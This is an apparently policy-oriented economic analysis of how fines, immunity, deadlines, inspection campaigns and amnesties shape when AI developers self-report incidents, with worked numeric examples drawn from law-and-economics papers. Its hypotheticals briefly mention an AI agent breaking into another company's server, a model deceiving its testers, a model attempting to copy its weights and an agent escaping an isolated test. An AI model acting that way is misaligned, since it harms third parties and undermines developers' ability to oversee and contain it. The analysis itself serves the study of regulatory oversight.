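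Suppose 100 developers each face a 10% chance of inspection and a $10 million fine for failing to isolate their tests. A violator that stays silent then has an expected loss of $1 million. Suppose also that 30 developers break the rule and each inspection costs $200,000. Without self-reporting, the authority inspects ten developers and spends $2 million. If it reduces the fine to $1 million for violators that report, they lose the same amount as they would expect to lose by staying silent, and all 30 report. The authority then inspects one in ten of the other 70, which costs $1.4 million.

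The discount has to be large when detection is unlikely. In this example it is $9 million, or 90% of the fine. If the chance of detection were 50%, a 50% discount would be enough. A 75% discount, which the EPA offers as partial relief, would attract only firms that put their chance of detection at 25% or more, even if the reduced fine were the only consequence of reporting. Kaplow and Shavell suspected that real discounts were often too small. They also argued that someone who confesses after the police have gathered substantial evidence should get only a small discount. Their argument is an economic reason to end protection at a cut-off, or to reduce it as investigators learn more.

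A fine that is certain has another advantage if a firm dislikes risk. Such a firm would rather pay $1 million for sure than face a 10% chance of losing $10 million, so the authority could charge slightly more than $1 million and still get the report.

Self-reporting still depends on inspections. If nobody ever inspects, a firm that stays silent faces no penalty, so it won't report if reporting carries any fine. Like Kaplow and Shavell, Arun Malik found that the best inspection rate may be higher with self-reporting than without it. One reason is that raising the rate is cheaper when the authority can skip firms that have reported. In Malik's independent model, published in 1993, pollution depends partly on chance. This resembles AI incidents more closely, because a developer can take precautions and still be unlucky, but Kaplow and Shavell's conclusions also hold if harm is a matter of chance.

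How much work a self-report saves the authority depends on how the authority finds violations. A self-report usually saves one inspection that the authority might have made, but if the authority already knows about an attack and is looking for the culprit, a self-report ends the search. Self-reports therefore save the most work in cases like the attack on Hugging Face, where the victim went public first. They would save almost none if inspectors were permanently stationed in a developer's offices, because the inspectors would have to stay there anyway.

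Processing reports also costs money. In the example, each report saves the authority $20,000 on average, because it removes a 10% chance of a $200,000 inspection. But the authority now has to process every violator's case instead of one in ten, so the scheme loses money if each case costs more than about $22,000 to process. An AI incident report that takes engineers weeks to assess might well cost more. The argument for collecting such reports would then depend on what the authority and other developers learn from them, which this model leaves out.

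In the model, all violators also face the same chance of detection. Feess and Walzl's *Heterogeneity and Optimal Self-Reporting* lets offenders privately learn their own chance before deciding whether to report. Consider two developers that each face a $10 million fine if caught. One has an agent that broke into another company's server, and it puts the chance of discovery at 30%. The other has a model that deceived its testers in an internal experiment, and it puts the chance at 2%. If the fine for reporting is $1 million, the first developer will report, because silence would cost it $3 million on average, but the second will not, because silence would cost it only $200,000. Lowering the reporting fine to $200,000 would bring in both, but the first developer would then pay $2.8 million less than it expected to lose by staying silent.

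Feess and Walzl find that the best discount for self-reporting gets smaller as offenders' chances of being caught vary more, at least if those chances are spread evenly between the lowest and the highest. Internal and external AI incidents probably differ a lot in how likely they are to be detected, so a single discount will either fail to get hidden incidents reported or be too generous for visible ones.

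### What full immunity does to deterrence

Full immunity sets *r* to zero. If reporting has no residual cost either, a developer can skip the isolation work, report the violation and lose nothing, so the $1 million deterrent disappears. In practice the residual cost restores some of the deterrent, but if it is too high, the developer won't report despite the immunity. The table uses the same 10% chance and $10 million fine, and assumes for simplicity that a developer whose violation is discovered loses nothing beyond the fine.

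| Residual cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence | Does the developer report under full immunity? | What the violation costs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1 million | Yes | $0 |
| $500,000 | $1 million | Yes | $500,000 |
| $1 million | $1 million | Yes, just | $1 million |
| $3 million | $1 million | No | $1 million |

If the residual cost is $500,000, immunity is more generous than necessary, because the authority could fine a developer $500,000 for a reported incident and still get the report and keep the full deterrent. If the residual cost is $3 million, immunity has no effect, because the developer stays silent and faces the same expected fine as before. To get a report, the authority would have to triple either the fine for silence or the chance of detection, or reduce the residual cost. If a lawsuit would also cost the developer $3 million after discovery, the expected cost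 of silence would rise to $1.3 million, still less than the $3 million cost of reporting.

If an incident broke no law, immunity does not weaken deterrence. The developer's decision whether to report then depends on the residual cost, the penalty for silence if reporting is required, and what else the developer would lose if the incident were discovered.

Kaplow and Shavell avoid the loss of deterrence by setting the reporting fine equal to the expected fine. Actual leniency programmes may set it much lower. *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement* (Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, 2025) models a company whose shareholders pay the manager in stock and profit from misconduct because fines are too low. A large discount for self-reporting makes the misconduct more profitable, so the company may engage in more of it before it reports. Total harm can rise even if the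 misconduct ends sooner. Fining the manager personally may not help, because companies routinely insure or indemnify their managers.

Admati and colleagues cite a policy that federal prosecutors in Manhattan introduced in 2026. Under the policy, companies that report their own fraud can escape prosecution and fines even if the press has already exposed it, provided they make reasonable efforts to compensate the victims. By Kaplow and Shavell's reasoning, a company whose fraud is already public would get almost no reduction in penalty for reporting it, because detection is almost certain.

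Their warning applies to violations that a developer chooses. Developers rarely profit from losing control of an agent, but they can profit from testing it faster and more cheaply than the rules allow. An immunity clause that covered inadequate testing as well as the loss of control could therefore make inadequate testing more attractive.

### Repairing the damage early

Innes (1999), in *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement*, points out that firms that don't report clean up only when an authority catches them. A lower penalty that encourages firms to report can therefore lead to earlier clean-up as well as save inspections.

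Suppose a prompt warning to the freight company would prevent $2 million of further harm, for example because its customers could change their passwords. If the developer doesn't report, there is a 90% chance that the company is never warned, so a report prevents $1.8 million of harm on average. Thirty such reports would prevent $54 million. This can justify a reporting fine below the expected fine, or even full immunity, despite some loss of deterrence. But if each violation also did $5 million of harm that no warning could undo, immunity would do more harm than good once it led eleven more developers to break the rule. Nobody has good estimates of these numbers for AI.

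The argument is weaker where a developer can repair the damage without telling anyone, for example by shutting down a faulty agent and rebuilding its test environment. Developers have commercial reasons to do this. A report helps mainly when someone else has to act, such as a victim whose data an agent copied or another developer with the same vulnerability. How quickly the firm reports then matters too, but these models mostly omit timing by representing reporting as a one-time choice.

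### Why a firm may stop looking

A firm cannot report a violation it doesn't know about. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) studies a firm that has to pay for an investigation to learn whether it is causing harm. The paper describes how the Coors Brewing Company reviewed its operations in Golden, Colorado, and discovered that spilled beer was producing illegal ethanol emissions. The state then sought more than $1 million in fines, although it would never have known about the emissions without the company's review.

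Investigating produces documents and potential whistleblowers, which make detection more likely. In an example by Pfaff and Sanchirico, the chance of detection is 30% for a firm that has investigated and 15% for one that has not. Suppose the harm is $1 million and the fine is $3.33 million. A firm that has investigated then faces an expected fine equal to the harm, so it will fix any problem that costs less than $1 million to fix, as it should. But a firm that has not investigated expects to pay only $500,000. If the repair would cost $700,000, the firm saves at least $200,000 by not investigating, while society loses $300,000 minus the cost of investigating.

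The authority could solve this by imposing a $6.67 million fine on firms that did not investigate, so that they also expect to pay $1 million. But it usually can't tell which firms investigated, so Pfaff and Sanchirico propose three indirect signs of investigation.

The most unusual of these is how the authority discovered the violation. In the paper's example, a revealing internal document turns up in 70% of detected cases if the firm had investigated, but in only 20% if it had not. With a fine of $1.33 million when there is such a document and $8 million otherwise, both kinds of firm expect to pay $1 million. A firm would pay much less if its own files incriminated it, whereas criminal law normally treats someone more harshly for knowing about a problem and leaving it alone.

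Disclosure can also serve as a sign that a firm has investigated, because a firm has to investigate before it has anything to disclose. The authority could charge $1 million for a violation that the firm reports and $6.67 million for one that the authority finds itself. A firm that has investigated would rather pay $1 million than face a 30% chance of paying $6.67 million. A firm that has not investigated also expects to pay $1 million, so it no longer gains by not investigating.

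Or the authority could add a fine for any problem that the firm would have fixed if it had looked. In the freight-company case, the developer would pay extra if a routine review of its logs would have revealed a flaw that was cheap to fix. The authority would need to know roughly what the repair cost, but it wouldn't need a report from the firm.

Pfaff and Sanchirico are cautious about relying on disclosure. A firm may report its minor violations to keep inspectors away from the serious ones, and a firm that has not investigated may invent moderate violations to avoid inspection. Even if every firm that finds a violation reports it, the authority has to stay ready to inspect, because a lower penalty for reporting encourages firms to report only if they believe they could be inspected.

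Frontier developers have similar reasons not to look for problems. Moran's bill would require them to report certain dangerous capabilities, and a developer that never tests for those capabilities has little to report. But developers need logs to find out why their agents fail, and customers pay for models that follow instructions, so a reporting duty seems unlikely to stop a developer from monitoring its agents altogether. It might more plausibly affect how long the developer keeps its logs, how many old incidents it reopens and whether its engineers write down their suspicions.

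Immunity encourages a firm to look for problems, because what it finds can no longer lead to a fine. But unconditional immunity removes the penalty for leaving those problems unfixed. The EPA avoids this by requiring companies to correct the violation, and an immunity clause for AI would need a similar condition.

### The race to report

More than one party often knows about a violation. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Ordered Leniency* (Landeo and Spier, 2018) models two wrongdoers who commit a harmful act together. Each one's penalty discount depends on who reports first, and if one reports, the authority is more likely to catch the other.

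Suppose two firms each face a fine of $10 million. If both stay silent, the chance of detection is 20%. If only one reports, the other's chance of detection rises to 75%. The authority reduces the fine to $2 million for the first firm to report and gives the second no reduction. If both report at once, a coin flip decides which counts as first.

| | The other stays silent | The other reports |
|---|---|---|
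| Expected cost of staying silent | $2 million | $7.5 million |
| Expected cost of reporting | $2 million | $6 million |

Reporting is never worse than keeping quiet and may be better, so both firms report immediately. Each then expects to pay $6 million, instead of the $2 million it would expect to pay if both kept quiet. Leniency here strengthens deterrence without more inspections, whereas Kaplow and Shavell's discount for a lone violator can only preserve it.

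The authority sometimes needs to give the second party to report a discount as well. If one party's report raised the other's chance of detection to only 40%, the other party would expect to pay $4 million if it stayed silent and an average of $6 million if it raced to report, so it would stay silent. The authority could fix this by charging the second reporter $6 million, which would lower the average cost of racing to $4 million.

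With a smaller discount, the outcome depends on trust. If the first reporter in the original example had to pay $3 million, each party would prefer to stay silent if it trusted the other to do the same, and would otherwise report. Landeo and Spier show that an authority can exploit distrust to get reports at a smaller discount, but parties that trust each other may both stay silent.

An incident might involve a developer, the contractor that built its test environment, and the freight company. The developer and the contractor fit the model best if the law holds both responsible for isolating the test. Both know what happened, either can supply evidence against the other, and both could be fined. But the laws and bills on frontier AI mostly impose reporting duties on developers. A contractor that faces no fine gains nothing from leniency, so it has no reason to race to report.

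Even a contractor that shares the liability may hesitate to report. Suppose it faces the fines in the table but would lose $8 million of future business by informing on its client. In a race, reporting would cost it $14 million on average, compared with $7.5 million for silence. Landeo and Spier's model describes one-off acts by people with no continuing relationship, while a testing contractor may depend on the same few developers for years. A developer that knows this has less reason to fear that its contractor will report it. Leniency would have to cover the contractor's own liability, and it still would not replace the lost business.

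The freight company doesn't fit the model because, as a victim, it has no share in the violation and needs no leniency. It can still make the developer hurry, since a complaint would raise the chance of discovery, but the two would not be competing for leniency. The relief for victims that the Super Intelligence Force reportedly discussed would also increase *p* for the developer. The basic reporting condition already covers that effect, and the authority doesn't need ordered leniency to get it.

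Ordered leniency might therefore work best where two developers, or a developer and a legally responsible partner, took part in the same violation. Experiments are needed to test whether people race to report first when the payoffs favor it.

### Where the models may not fit AI developers

Kaplow and Shavell assume that violators know what they did, though they acknowledge that a firm may not realise that the law regulates a chemical it uses. AI developers face more uncertainty, since the reporting laws are new and courts have hardly interpreted them. If a developer thinks there is only a 40% chance that a strange event counts as a violation, the expected fine for silence in the $10 million example falls from $1 million to $400,000. This doubt does not similarly reduce the publicity and delay that follow a report. Clearer definitions would raise the expected fine for silence even if the fines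 themselves stayed the same.

The models also need an authority that can measure harm. In Kaplow and Shavell's version with acts of different severity, a firm could report a serious violation as a minor one. To prevent this, the authority continues to inspect firms that report lesser violations. Suppose the maximum fine is $10 million and the reporting fine is $1 million for a serious violation and $400,000 for a minor one. The authority inspects 10% of the firms that report nothing, 6.25% of those that report a minor violation, and none of those that report a serious one. A firm that disguises a serious violation as a minor one then pays $400,000 and faces a 6.25% chance of paying another $9.6 million. Its expected total is $1 million, the same as the fine for reporting the violation accurately.

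An authority would probably struggle to set such a scale for AI. A model that tried to copy its weights and failed has done no damage, but it may be more alarming than an agent that deleted a customer's files. If the authority can't rank the two, it doesn't know which developer to keep inspecting. A fixed fine for late or missing reports avoids measuring harm, but it gives developers no more reason to disclose their worst incidents than their minor ones.

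The models also assume that fines can be large enough to affect a firm's decision. Kaplow and Shavell treat the maximum fine as something like a person's entire wealth. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum of $1 million is 0.01% of revenue. The EU's maximum of 3% of turnover would be $300 million, and the daily penalties in Moran's bill would reach the same amount after 150 days. The models may therefore describe a developer's response to California's law poorly, but they may describe its response to the EU law or Moran's bill reasonably well if authorities impose fines near those limits.

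If fines are negligible, immunity is worth little and the reporting condition reduces to *k* ≤ *p* × *m*. A developer with a 10% chance of discovery then reports only if exposure would cost it at least ten times as much as coming forward. If coming forward costs $3 million, exposure has to cost at least $30 million, or $150 million for an internal incident with a 2% chance of discovery. A scandal over a cover-up might cost a large developer that much in lost customers or a delayed product, so some developers may report even where fines are trivial. An authority could strengthen that incentive by naming developers it catches hiding incidents and keeping the reports of those that come forward confidential.

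## Models of when a firm reports

A developer that does not report an incident today can still report it next month. Whether it would pick a convenient time to report depends on how reporting now compares with reporting slightly later.

### The waiting rule

The comparison needs five quantities:

- *b* is what the firm gains from each month of silence, for example because it can keep using a cheap test environment.
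- *R* is the total cost of reporting, which includes any remaining fine and the residual cost.
- *F* is the total cost if the authority finds the violation first.
- λ (lambda) is the monthly detection rate.
- *r* now stands for the monthly discount rate, which measures how much the firm prefers paying later to paying sooner.

If the firm waits one more day, it keeps a day's worth of *b* and pays *R* a day later, which saves a day's interest. But the authority may find the violation during that day, and the firm would then pay *F* instead of *R*. A short delay therefore pays while

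*b* + *rR* > λ(*F* − *R*)

*Dynamic Amnesty Programs* (Kapon, 2022) gives a more general formula for an offender that gains from crime over time, risks detection and chooses when to confess. The formula reduces to this rule when the amounts are constant.

If none of the five quantities changes, the rule gives the same result every day, so the firm reports at once or never. A firm that plans to report late must expect at least one of them to change. It may expect the detection rate to rise, reporting to do it less harm, or silence to become less valuable.

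A product launch is an example of the last of these. Suppose silence is worth $1 million to a developer in the month before a launch, because a report might delay it, and $100,000 a month afterwards. If *F* is $10 million, *R* is $2 million and the detection rate is 2% a month, a month's delay costs the developer about $160,000 in added risk. It will wait for the launch and report the next day. If intensive inspections raised the detection rate to 10%, the added risk would be $800,000, which is still less than $1 million, so the developer would not report any earlier.

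### Waiting for a campaign

Suppose that silence is always worth $100,000 a month, with *F* and *R* as before and a discount rate of zero. The firm should wait if the detection rate is below 1.25% a month ($100,000 divided by $8 million) and report if it is higher. Each year the authority runs a two-month enforcement campaign, which raises the detection rate from 0.5% a month to 10%.

| Detection | Monthly rate | Gain from a month's silence | Added risk from a month's silence | By the waiting rule, the firm |
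|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet months | 0.5% | $100,000 | $40,000 | waits |
| Campaign | 10% | $100,000 | $800,000 | reports |
| Same yearly effort, spread evenly | 2.1% | $100,000 | $167,000 | reports at once |

If the firm knows when the campaign starts, it reports just before. A firm that discovers its violation just after one campaign can wait ten months for the next, which cuts its expected cost from $2 million to about $1.41 million. If the authority spread the same effort evenly over the year, the firm would report on the day it discovered the violation. The authority could easily mistake the burst of reports before a campaign for success, although many of the firms would have reported months earlier under even enforcement.

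The waiting rule covers only short delays, so it doesn't settle whether the firm would do better to stay silent through the whole campaign. Over two months at 10% a month, the firm has about an 18% chance of being caught and paying $10 million. If it isn't caught, it can wait another ten quiet months and report before the next campaign. The expected cost of this plan is $2.79 million, more than the $2 million the firm would pay by reporting on the eve of the campaign, so staying silent is worse here.

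This could reverse if the authority left more than about 28 months between campaigns, because the quiet time would then be worth the risk. A firm would also sit out yearly campaigns of the same intensity if they lasted less than about four weeks. If the authority could no longer punish the violation after the campaign ended, for instance because a limitation period had run out, sitting it out would cost only $1.63 million. A short, rare campaign may therefore produce few reports, even from firms that expect it.

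The gain from silence is the hardest of these amounts to estimate for a frontier developer. A developer that has already fixed its test environment may gain almost nothing from another month of silence except a delay in the lawsuit and headlines. With *b* at zero and a discount rate of 1% a month, it would gain only $20,000 by delaying a $2 million cost by a month, and would report at any detection rate above 0.25% a month. Campaigns therefore matter most for violations that keep saving the developer money.

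### If the start is secret

An authority can hide the date of a campaign, but firms may notice once it begins. If they can't tell, and know only that the authority runs a campaign for two months in every twelve, they put the chance that one is under way at about one in six. They then expect a detection rate of about 2.1% a month, the same as with even enforcement, and report at once.

Frontier developers would probably notice an inspection campaign, because there are few of them, inspections would take up their staff's time, and news would spread. If campaigns start at random, after ten quiet months on average, and a developer can report as soon as it sees one start, it will wait until then, because it can still report before inspectors are likely to find the violation. Keeping the timing secret changes its behaviour only if noticing the campaign and preparing a report would take more than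 about four weeks. An authority could achieve the same effect by starting each campaign with raids that catch more than 7.5% of unreported violations before anyone can react.

Even a secret audit schedule stops deterring violations if no audit happens for long enough. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (Lukyanov, 2026) models a firm that doesn't know whether its inspector can audit more by making an effort or is constrained and seldom manages an audit. Each period without an audit makes the firm more confident that the inspector is constrained. After enough such periods in a row, the firm violates the rules even if the inspector is trying as hard as it can to audit.

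The same learning could discourage self-reports. Suppose a developer thinks its inspector is equally likely to detect violations at 4% or at 0.5% a month, so its initial estimate is 2.25%. After about three years without an inspection, its estimate falls below 1.25%, the threshold under which a short delay is profitable. A developer that looks ahead may keep quiet much sooner, because silence is very profitable if the inspector turns out to be weak. Even an audit that finds no violations can restore a developer's belief in the inspector, so authorities have a reason to tell developers about such audits. Developers have little experience with the authorities that enforce the new AI laws, so the first few years may shape their estimates more than later years.

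### Cut-offs

If the cut-off for immunity is a campaign's announcement, and the announcement comes on a predictable date, such as the first working day of each year, the firm waits until the day before to report. The cut-off brings the report forward only by the time between the announcement and the start of inspections.

An unpredictable announcement works better. Suppose announcements come without warning, on average after ten quiet months, inspections follow immediately, and the authority offers protection again when the campaign ends. Reporting during the campaign then costs as much as getting caught. A firm that has not reported before the campaign starts will wait until it ends to report, at an expected cost of $3.27 million instead of $2 million. Each month of delay therefore carries a one in ten chance of losing $1.27 million, which adds $127,000 to the $40,000 of ordinary risk, for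 a total of $167,000 a month. The firm gains only $100,000 a month by staying silent, so it reports at once.

The drawback is that firms that discover violations during the campaign can't get protection either, although they are under the most pressure to report. They would also wait for the campaign to end. The authority could keep protection open for violations discovered after the announcement, but every firm would then claim that it discovered its violation after the announcement.

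A cut-off triggered by an inspection notice to the individual firm avoids this problem, because the rest of the industry can still report. News that one developer has received a notice may also push others to report. However, each developer can wait until it thinks its own notice is close.

### Clocks, and dates that nobody can check

If protection is available only for reports made within 21 days of discovery, the firm in the example can save about $41,000 by using all 21 days, but it can't wait ten months for the next campaign and still be protected. Its choice is between reporting in time and never reporting. Never reporting would cost it about $4.8 million on average with yearly campaigns, so it reports by the deadline.

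The clock works only with enforcement. If the authority never ran campaigns and the chance of detection stayed at 0.5% a month, the violation would go undiscovered for more than 16 years on average. A firm that expected to gain $100,000 a month for that long would not report, whether or not there was a clock.

A firm that misses the deadline may also have no reason to report. Once the penalty for reporting equals the penalty for getting caught, *F* − *R* is zero, and a higher detection rate no longer makes reporting attractive. This could happen to an honest developer whose engineers recognise an incident quickly but whose lawyers learn of it a month later. Keeping part of the reduction available after the deadline would give such a developer a reason to come forward, although it would also lower the penalty for other firms that miss the deadline.

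The more serious weakness is that a developer can misstate the date of discovery. One that found its violation in March can report just before a January campaign and claim that it found the violation only a week earlier. If the authority cannot disprove this, the developer waits as long as it would without a clock, and the records show that it met the deadline.

In the example, waiting ten months and lying about the date saves the firm about $540,000 compared with an honest report on day 21. If the lie is exposed, the firm loses its protection and pays $10 million instead of $2 million, so lying stops being worthwhile once the chance of exposure reaches about 7%. An additional $10 million penalty for false dates would lower that threshold to about 3%. Engineers at a frontier developer discuss an agent's strange behaviour in chat messages and code comments, and several of them usually know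 when they first saw it. The chance of exposure might reach 7% if the authority can obtain those records and employees can safely speak to it.

Setting the reporting deadline from the date of the incident would avoid disputes over when the developer discovered it, since server logs usually show when an agent acted. But a developer that honestly didn't discover an incident until long afterward would already have missed the deadline, and it would have less reason to search its logs for others.

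### Protection that shrinks

An authority can reduce protection gradually instead of ending it abruptly. The cost of reporting then rises each month, which adds to the cost of delay. In the quiet months of the example, each month of silence brings the firm $100,000 and adds $40,000 of risk, so the cost of reporting would have to rise by slightly more than $60,000 a month to make the firm report at once. That increase is small compared with the fine, and with the $2 million a day that Moran's bill allows as a penalty for late reports.

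If a firm's protection shrinks as time passes after it discovers an incident, the firm can lie about the discovery date. *Inducing Environmental Disclosures* (Wang, Sun and de Véricourt, 2016) offers a way around this problem. In its model, a hazard such as a leak appears at a random time, and only the firm knows about it. The regulator can inspect at a cost, and it can also reward the firm for coming forward.

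ESMT Berlin's *How to make firms disclose environmental violations* (2018) describes the best policy in the model as a simple cycle. The regulator inspects periodically. The reward for disclosure is highest just after an inspection, shrinks at a rate tied to what the firm could gain by delaying, and reaches zero at the next inspection before returning to its highest level. The reward can be a subsidy or a reduced penalty, and the firm still has to clean up.

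The reward depends on the time since the last inspection, which everyone knows, so the regulator doesn't need to find out when the firm discovered the hazard. In the campaign example, the authority could offer an additional discount of $585,000 right after each campaign and reduce it to zero by the day before the next one. Reporting would then cost $1.41 million at first and $2 million at the end. A firm would expect to pay the same whether it reported immediately or waited until that last day, and a slightly steeper schedule would make reporting immediately the better choice.

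The discount weakens deterrence only slightly, because a firm that planned to wait already expected to pay only $1.41 million. Firms also can't profit from holding back a report until the discount resets, because they would first have to get through the campaign, at an expected total cost of $2.79 million.

The model concerns events that the firm did not cause, such as equipment failures. It would cover an agent that escapes from a carefully isolated test, but not a developer's decision to skimp on isolation. A developer that can choose when to break a rule would do so just after an inspection, when detection is least likely and the discount is largest. Legislators could limit the discount to incidents in which the developer had taken the required precautions. They would also need to require regular inspections, which the laws on frontier AI mostly lack.

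### Offers that come and go

Kapon arrives at a different cycle because he assumes that detection is equally likely at all times, that the authority can't change that likelihood, and that the offender's gain starts high and later falls.

Suppose a violation earns a developer $300,000 a month while a product is new, and this falls to $50,000 at an unpredictable time, after ten months on average. The detection rate is 2% a month, *F* is $10 million and *R* is $2 million. If the developer can always report for $2 million, it waits until profits fall before reporting, at an expected cost of $0.83 million net of profits. If it believes today is its last chance to report, it reports today for $2 million, because never reporting has an expected net cost of $5.4 million.

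A single chance to report does nothing about developers that break the rules later. Kapon's solution is to repeat the best offer at intervals long enough that an offender with high gains won't wait for the next one, which in this example would be about 22 months. Between offers, the authority can charge more for a report and still get reports from developers whose gains have already dropped, because waiting is risky for them and brings in little. The cost of reporting would start at about $3.9 million after each offer and fall to $2 million by the next.

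The cost of reporting therefore falls over Kapon's cycle and rises over the cycle in Wang and colleagues' model. Kapon's model fits offenders who want to keep offending for now and can't foresee any increase in detection. Wang and colleagues' model fits firms that know the next inspection is approaching. An authority that confused the two and lowered the cost of reporting as a campaign approached would give developers a second reason to wait.

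Kapon's model also assumes that an offender can stop offending only by reporting, as with army deserters, but a developer can often fix its test environment without telling anyone. And offenders have to believe the authority when it says that the next good offer is 22 months away. A possible extension, which the Super Intelligence Force reportedly left open for its liability relief, weakens a deadline because a company that expects more time can let the first date pass.

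### When predictable inspections help

In the campaign example, predictability only delays reports. Economists disagree about how widely that result applies, partly because they have studied different kinds of misconduct.

Edward Lazear's *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006) shows that keeping enforcement locations secret can weaken deterrence. If drivers don't know where the police are, they expect a small risk of being caught on every road. When that risk is too small to slow anyone down, the police do better to announce where they will be, so that drivers obey the limit at least on those roads.

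Applied to self-reports, this argument supports letting developers know whom an authority will inspect. Suppose the authority oversees ten developers like the one in the example and its detection rate for each is only 0.8% a month. None of them reports, because the rate is below the 1.25% needed for them to report. If the authority tells six developers that it will concentrate on them, their rate rises to 1.33% and they report. If it chooses the six but keeps their names secret, each of the ten still expects a rate of 0.8% and doesn't report.

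Jan Eeckhout, Nicola Persico and Petra Todd argued in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (2010) that police can do better by cracking down on one arbitrary group and leaving a similar group alone than by treating everyone equally. With speeding, the groups can take turns, because drivers decide whether to speed on each trip. But a developer that knows its turn comes next year can wait until then to report an old violation, so a rotating crackdown can delay reports just as a yearly campaign does.

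Concentrating on some developers helps only if the authority has too few resources to cover them all. If it could achieve 2.1% for everyone, all ten would report without any announcement, and naming six would give the other four less reason to report. The authority might also find it hard to defend ignoring a frontier developer just because it was not on the list.

The best inspection schedule also depends on what the authority wants from inspections. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2018) models a firm that wants a reputation for quality and a regulator that can check quality at a cost. Random inspections work best if the regulator mainly wants the firm to make an effort, and regular reviews work best if it mainly wants up-to-date information. If it wants both, it can put recently inspected firms on one list and the rest on another, and inspect firms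 on the second list at random.

Such a policy can discourage self-reports. If a developer knows that inspectors won't return for six months, only victims, employees or others can detect an incident during that time, and the developer can safely hold back a report that it would otherwise have made. A discount that shrinks over time could compensate for this, as in the policy for environmental hazards.

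An authority may also promise random inspections and then save money by not carrying them out. *Relational enforcement* (Achim and Knoepfle, 2024) models a regulator that cannot bind itself in advance. The paper mentions the US aviation regulator, which increasingly let manufacturers certify their own aircraft to cut costs. By 2018 Boeing was certifying nearly all of its own work, and two crashes of its 737 MAX followed.

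In their model, a firm can try to comply but sometimes fails, and it tells the regulator whether it is complying. While it reports compliance, it pays nothing, but the regulator inspects it at fixed intervals and imposes the maximum fine if the report was false. While it admits non-compliance, it pays a steady fine and the regulator does not inspect it. It also pays a lump sum when it first admits the problem, which is smaller if it admits it early. Without that reduction, the firm might wait, hoping to fix the problem before the next inspection.

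Fixed dates help here because the firm can see whether the regulator has kept to the schedule. If an inspection due in June doesn't happen, the firm learns that the regulator isn't doing its inspections. The regulator therefore has a reason to turn up, because otherwise it would lose the firm's cooperation. With random inspections, a lazy regulator can blame chance for a long gap. But random inspections are cheaper and work better if the regulator can truly commit to them. Achim and Knoepfle suggest having one body draw up the inspection plan and another carry it out, or drawing the sample in a way that outsiders can verify.

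Predictable inspection dates also work less well if a firm can change its compliance quickly. An inspection in June is evidence of how the firm operated in May only if it could not have fixed its problems the day before the inspection. Aircraft factories change slowly, but a developer can reconfigure a test environment in an afternoon. Fixed dates would therefore probably be a poor way to check how a developer isolates its agents, although they may suit things that are hard to change, such as who can access model weights.

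The best timing for inspections also depends on the firm's task. Achim and Knoepfle cite a result that, when a regulator can commit to an inspection policy, random inspections work better if the firm has to prevent a breakdown, and fixed dates work better if it has to achieve a breakthrough. A distant inspection does less to deter a firm from shirking on prevention, because a breakdown may happen first. A firm that shirks on a breakthrough only delays its project, so the inspection still catches it. Keeping agents contained is a matter of prevention, which again favours random timing.

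*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) considers how outside evaluators working inside AI companies should time their reviews. It warns that a predictable schedule gives developers time to select documents and influence their staff. Evidence from another field supports this concern: Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, found that US nursing homes slacken after an inspection and make more effort as the next one approaches. The proposals for AI include regular reviews, reviews after certain events and unannounced spot checks, in any combination. A review after an event can't begin until the developer tells the evaluators that the event has occurred.

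Combining regular reviews with spot checks would keep some of the advantages of both. In the campaign example, suppose the authority keeps its yearly campaign and adds spot checks that raise the chance of detection in the quiet months from 0.5% to 1.3% a month. The added risk of waiting is then $104,000 a month, slightly more than a developer gains by staying silent, so developers no longer benefit from waiting for the campaign.

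### Why cartel members apply late

Cartels are agreements between companies to keep prices high. Competition authorities offer leniency to members that report the cartel, usually with the best terms for the first to apply. Dennis Gärtner and Jun Zhou studied European cases and found that the first application often came long after the cartel had collapsed and its members had nothing more to gain from it.

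The waiting rule can explain a delay in reporting if detection is unlikely enough, because a company still prefers to pay later. The delay is harder to explain when several companies can report, since each should fear that another will apply for leniency first. In *Corporate Leniency in a Dynamic World* (Gärtner, 2013), this fear can make companies report long before detection is likely.

Suppose the fines are the same as in the earlier race between two firms: $2 million for the first to report, $10 million for the other, and an average of $6 million each if they report together. A firm that ignored the other would report once the chance of detection exceeded 20%. Each month, that chance rises or falls by six percentage points with equal probability.

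At 15%, each company knows that the chance may be 21% next month, and that both would then report. Waiting therefore costs it at least $3 million on average (half of $6 million), while reporting now costs $2 million, so each will report at 15%. The same calculation then applies at 9%, because the chance may be 15% next month, and then at 3%, so the companies end up reporting even though nobody is close to catching them.

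How the authority treats the second company matters more here than how generous it is to the first. If the second paid only $4 million, reporting together would cost each company $3 million on average. The prospect of next month's race would then add only $1.5 million to the cost of waiting, which may not be enough to make anyone report at 15%.

The argument also depends on conditions changing gradually. If the main danger is a surprise raid, the companies never reach the stage at which each starts to worry about the other reporting. Suppose silence is worth $100,000 a month to each company, and each month there is a 2% chance of a raid that sends both rushing to report at an average cost of $6 million, which is $4 million more than reporting now. The expected loss from waiting is only $80,000 a month (2% of $4 million), so neither company reports before the raid if it expects the other to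 wait. Sudden shocks like this may account for the late applications, though Gärtner cautions that such explanations need a reason why the changes are sudden.

An AI developer usually has no partner that might report first, so it can wait for a campaign without this fear. Victims and employees still raise its detection rate. The rate would rise gradually as more engineers learned about an incident, but it would jump unexpectedly if a victim published a blog post.

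### Expected amnesties

An amnesty temporarily reduces the penalties for violations that companies report. Companies that expect one have another reason to delay reporting, and perhaps to break the rules in the first place.

*The Occurrence of Tax Amnesties* (Bayer, Oberhofer and Winner, 2014) models taxpayers who first decide how much income to declare and can later declare more if the government announces an amnesty. They care less about future fines than about tax due today. The more likely they think an amnesty is, the less they declare at first, because they expect a chance to reduce their risk later.

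The effect can be large. With the numbers from one of the paper's examples and one unit of income set at $100,000, a taxpayer with an income of $150,000 hides $80,000 if an amnesty is impossible and $100,000 if it has a 50% chance. If the amnesty comes, the taxpayer declares enough to leave $60,000 hidden, whichever amount was hidden at first. If it doesn't, the government loses the tax on another $20,000 because the taxpayer hoped for one.

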